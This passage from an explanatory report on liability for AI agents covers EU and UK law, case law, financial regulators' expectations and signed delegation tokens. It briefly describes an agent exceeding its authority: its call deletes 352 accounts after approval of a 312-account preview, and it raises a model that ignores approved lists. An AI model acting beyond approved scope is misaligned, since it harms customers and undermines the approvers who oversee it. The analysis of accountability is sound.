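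Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken initial steps and five that had made no known public progress. Germany put the directive into law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Ireland's government had said that it would meet the deadline, but on 4 December it still hadn't published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

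According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's law lets a court order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence even if they aren't parties to the case. A model provider could therefore have to produce its part of an agent's records, though it may refuse in order to protect trade secrets. Its failure to disclose evidence doesn't trigger the presumption against the defendant.

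The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, so the older directive will govern many disputes for years. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October 2026. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and its final report is due late that year.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Companies have had little success in arguing that software acted independently of them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A page linked from the same answer contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held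 Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer as evidence. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't provide the relevant part, so that defence failed. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement, not an action such as a deletion.

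A court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result the same month. A business information website's software had assigned a notice to the wrong company, and the site reported that this company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automated, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software.

California has since excluded the defence by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. In the deletion case, the company couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could argue that the supplier of a faulty deletion tool was partly at fault.

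*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software provider is also liable for decisions that its customers delegate to its software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported his claim that no person had reviewed his application. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court let an age-discrimination claim go forward as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

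### What financial regulators expect

Financial regulators mostly apply existing rules to agents. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, covered AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, released in December 2025. According to Rhodes and Kang, this was the first of the annual reports to set out considerations for agents that carry out tasks autonomously. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must be involved, track agents' actions and restrict what they may do.

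The report creates no new legal duties, but FINRA's existing rules require firms to supervise their business and keep records of it. A broker that lets an AI agent place trades must still supervise those trades, even if no employee decided to make them.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a similar approach. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), without proposing new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made their systems harder to audit. One firm had to redesign a product after the provider retired the underlying model.

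The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in the parts of the business they run. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), they needn't be technical experts, but they must understand enough to question how their teams use AI. The FCA also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person catching an AI system's mistakes. If people have to step in repeatedly, the firm should consider changing the system.

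Firms remain accountable for AI they buy from others, and the FCA criticised some for accepting suppliers' assurances without testing them. This may be common. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, reported in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 81% of respondents relied on supplier assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. The detailed results cover only 105 responses, and the figure doesn't show how many of those firms also ran their own tests.

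On 30 October, the FCA and three other British regulators stated jointly that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The FCA followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA asks firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank would need to know that it was dealing with an agent, what the customer had consented to and what the agent was allowed to do.

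### Signed delegation of authority

Tobin South and colleagues propose a technical answer to the bank's problem in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, widely used standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another and give it limited access. Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

1. An identity token establishes who the user is.
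2. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its provider, abilities and limits.
3. A delegation token links the other two and states what the user allows the agent to do, for how long and under what conditions.

When the agent contacts a service, the service checks the signatures and compares the request with the delegation token. In the deletion case, the token might allow the agent to delete inactive accounts on the employee's behalf until six that evening. A deletion at two the next morning would fail, and the log would show whose authority the agent had tried to use.

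Users don't naturally write permissions in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate an instruction such as "tidy up old accounts" into precise permissions, which a person could inspect before the agent starts. The translation could be wrong, so it needs to be checked as carefully as any other preview.

In Rhodes and Kang's system, revoking a permission doesn't invalidate actions already taken under it. If an employee withdrew an AI agent's authority at 02:05, a deletion the agent made at 02:01 would still count as authorised. Without that rule, someone could disown an action by revoking permission after seeing the result.

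A valid token shows that someone delegated authority, but not that they had that authority to give. If company policy allows only customer-service staff to request deletions, a token from a salesperson could have a valid signature and still not authorize a deletion. A broad permission also doesn't make everything done under it the user's fault. An employee who lets an agent delete inactive accounts hasn't accepted responsibility for every flaw in the deletion tool.

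### The deletion under three sets of facts

In each version below, the agent's call removes 352 accounts after the engineer approves a preview showing 312. The shares of blame are moral judgements, and a court could decide differently under local law or the companies' contracts.

In the first version, the preview was wrong. All 352 accounts were already inactive, but the dry run missed 40 that the company stored in a second database, and the engineer had no reasonable way to notice. The fault lies mainly with the team that built or tested the dry run, or with an outside supplier if the company bought the tool. If that team had reported the problem months earlier and a manager had kept the tool in use anyway, much of the blame would move to the manager. An investigator could confirm the defect by running the dry run on a restored copy of the data, where it would again report 312 accounts.

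In the second version, which is the original case, nothing bound the approval to the 312 accounts in the preview. The tool and the nightly job both did what their developers intended. The main fault lies with whoever designed or accepted an approval process that let the data change before execution, especially if they knew about the job. The engineer had approved only the accounts in the preview. If the company had never assigned anyone to check how the systems worked together, its management would be to blame.

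In the third version, the preview included a clear warning: "A scheduled job will mark more accounts inactive tonight. Approve a fixed list or wait until tomorrow." The engineer understood the warning and had time to act on it, but approved the open-ended deletion because she wanted to finish. She now bears a substantial share of the blame. She would bear less if the same warning had appeared on every deletion, including harmless ones, or if her manager had told her not to delay the work. The designers would still bear some blame, because software that could detect the danger could also have blocked the deletion.

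| | Preview wrong | Preview right but unbound | Warning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the extra 40 deletions | The call and the defective dry run | The call, the nightly job and the missing guard | The same, plus the engineer's choice |
| Who is mainly to blame | The tool's developers or testers | The designers of the approval process, or management | The engineer, with a share for the designers |
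| Who explains it to customers | The company | The company | The company |
| Who normally compensates them | The company, which may recover money from a supplier | The company | The company |

The customers' position barely changes, because employers are generally responsible for mistakes that employees make in their work. Customers shouldn't have to work out which team was at fault before they can get an answer.

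The model provider contributed in every version, because its model issued the call to delete by status. That alone doesn't make the provider blameworthy, since the company's tool accepted such calls. The provider might be blameworthy if it had promised that its model would always use approved lists, or had known but not disclosed that the model often ignored them.

A log entry recording only that the engineer approved a deletion at 23:10 would fit all three versions. The investigator would need the stored preview with any warning, the data used to produce the preview, and the time of the nightly job to tell them apart.

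### When logs and approvals shift blame onto users

Critics object that logs and approvals can protect the organisation instead of the people affected. Wilczek warns that employees with a long queue of unexplained recommendations will "just click through" and then take the blame. A legal commentary published by Mondaq calls such approvers "decorative trim". Most of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command, so an organisation can't claim that similar mistakes by its own approvers are unforeseeable.

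Logs can make this worse. They usually record the engineer's name and the time of the approval, but the designers may have decided against an atomic guard months earlier, in a meeting that left no entry. An investigator who relies on the log will find the engineer first and may never find the designers. The company also owns the log and decides who can read it.

Recording more of the decisions made above the engineer would protect her better than abolishing the records. The company could log who accepted the approval process, who set the deadlines and who decided to keep a faulty tool in use. It could also record how many requests she had handled that day, and give her access to her own approvals. Without records, her manager could still blame her, and she would have no evidence to defend herself, such as the stored copy of the preview that clears her in the first two versions of the deletion.

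A manager could use the log to discipline the engineer for approving the preview after four seconds, even if her workload allowed no more time per request. The company should therefore decide in advance what it may use data on how people work for, and assess the workload before judging the person.

The objection is strongest when the approver is a consumer, who has no say in the system's design and no employer to answer for her mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system can often undo the transaction if she reports the error promptly and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A confirmation screen can give her that chance, which removes this protection and can leave her to bear the loss.

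Suppose a shopper means to order one printer, types 11, and clicks "confirm" on a screen that shows the quantity in small print. The company can argue that she had a chance to correct the mistake, and its log will contain her click. Whether she had a real chance depends on what the screen showed and how clearly, so the company should have to produce a record of the screen as well as the click.
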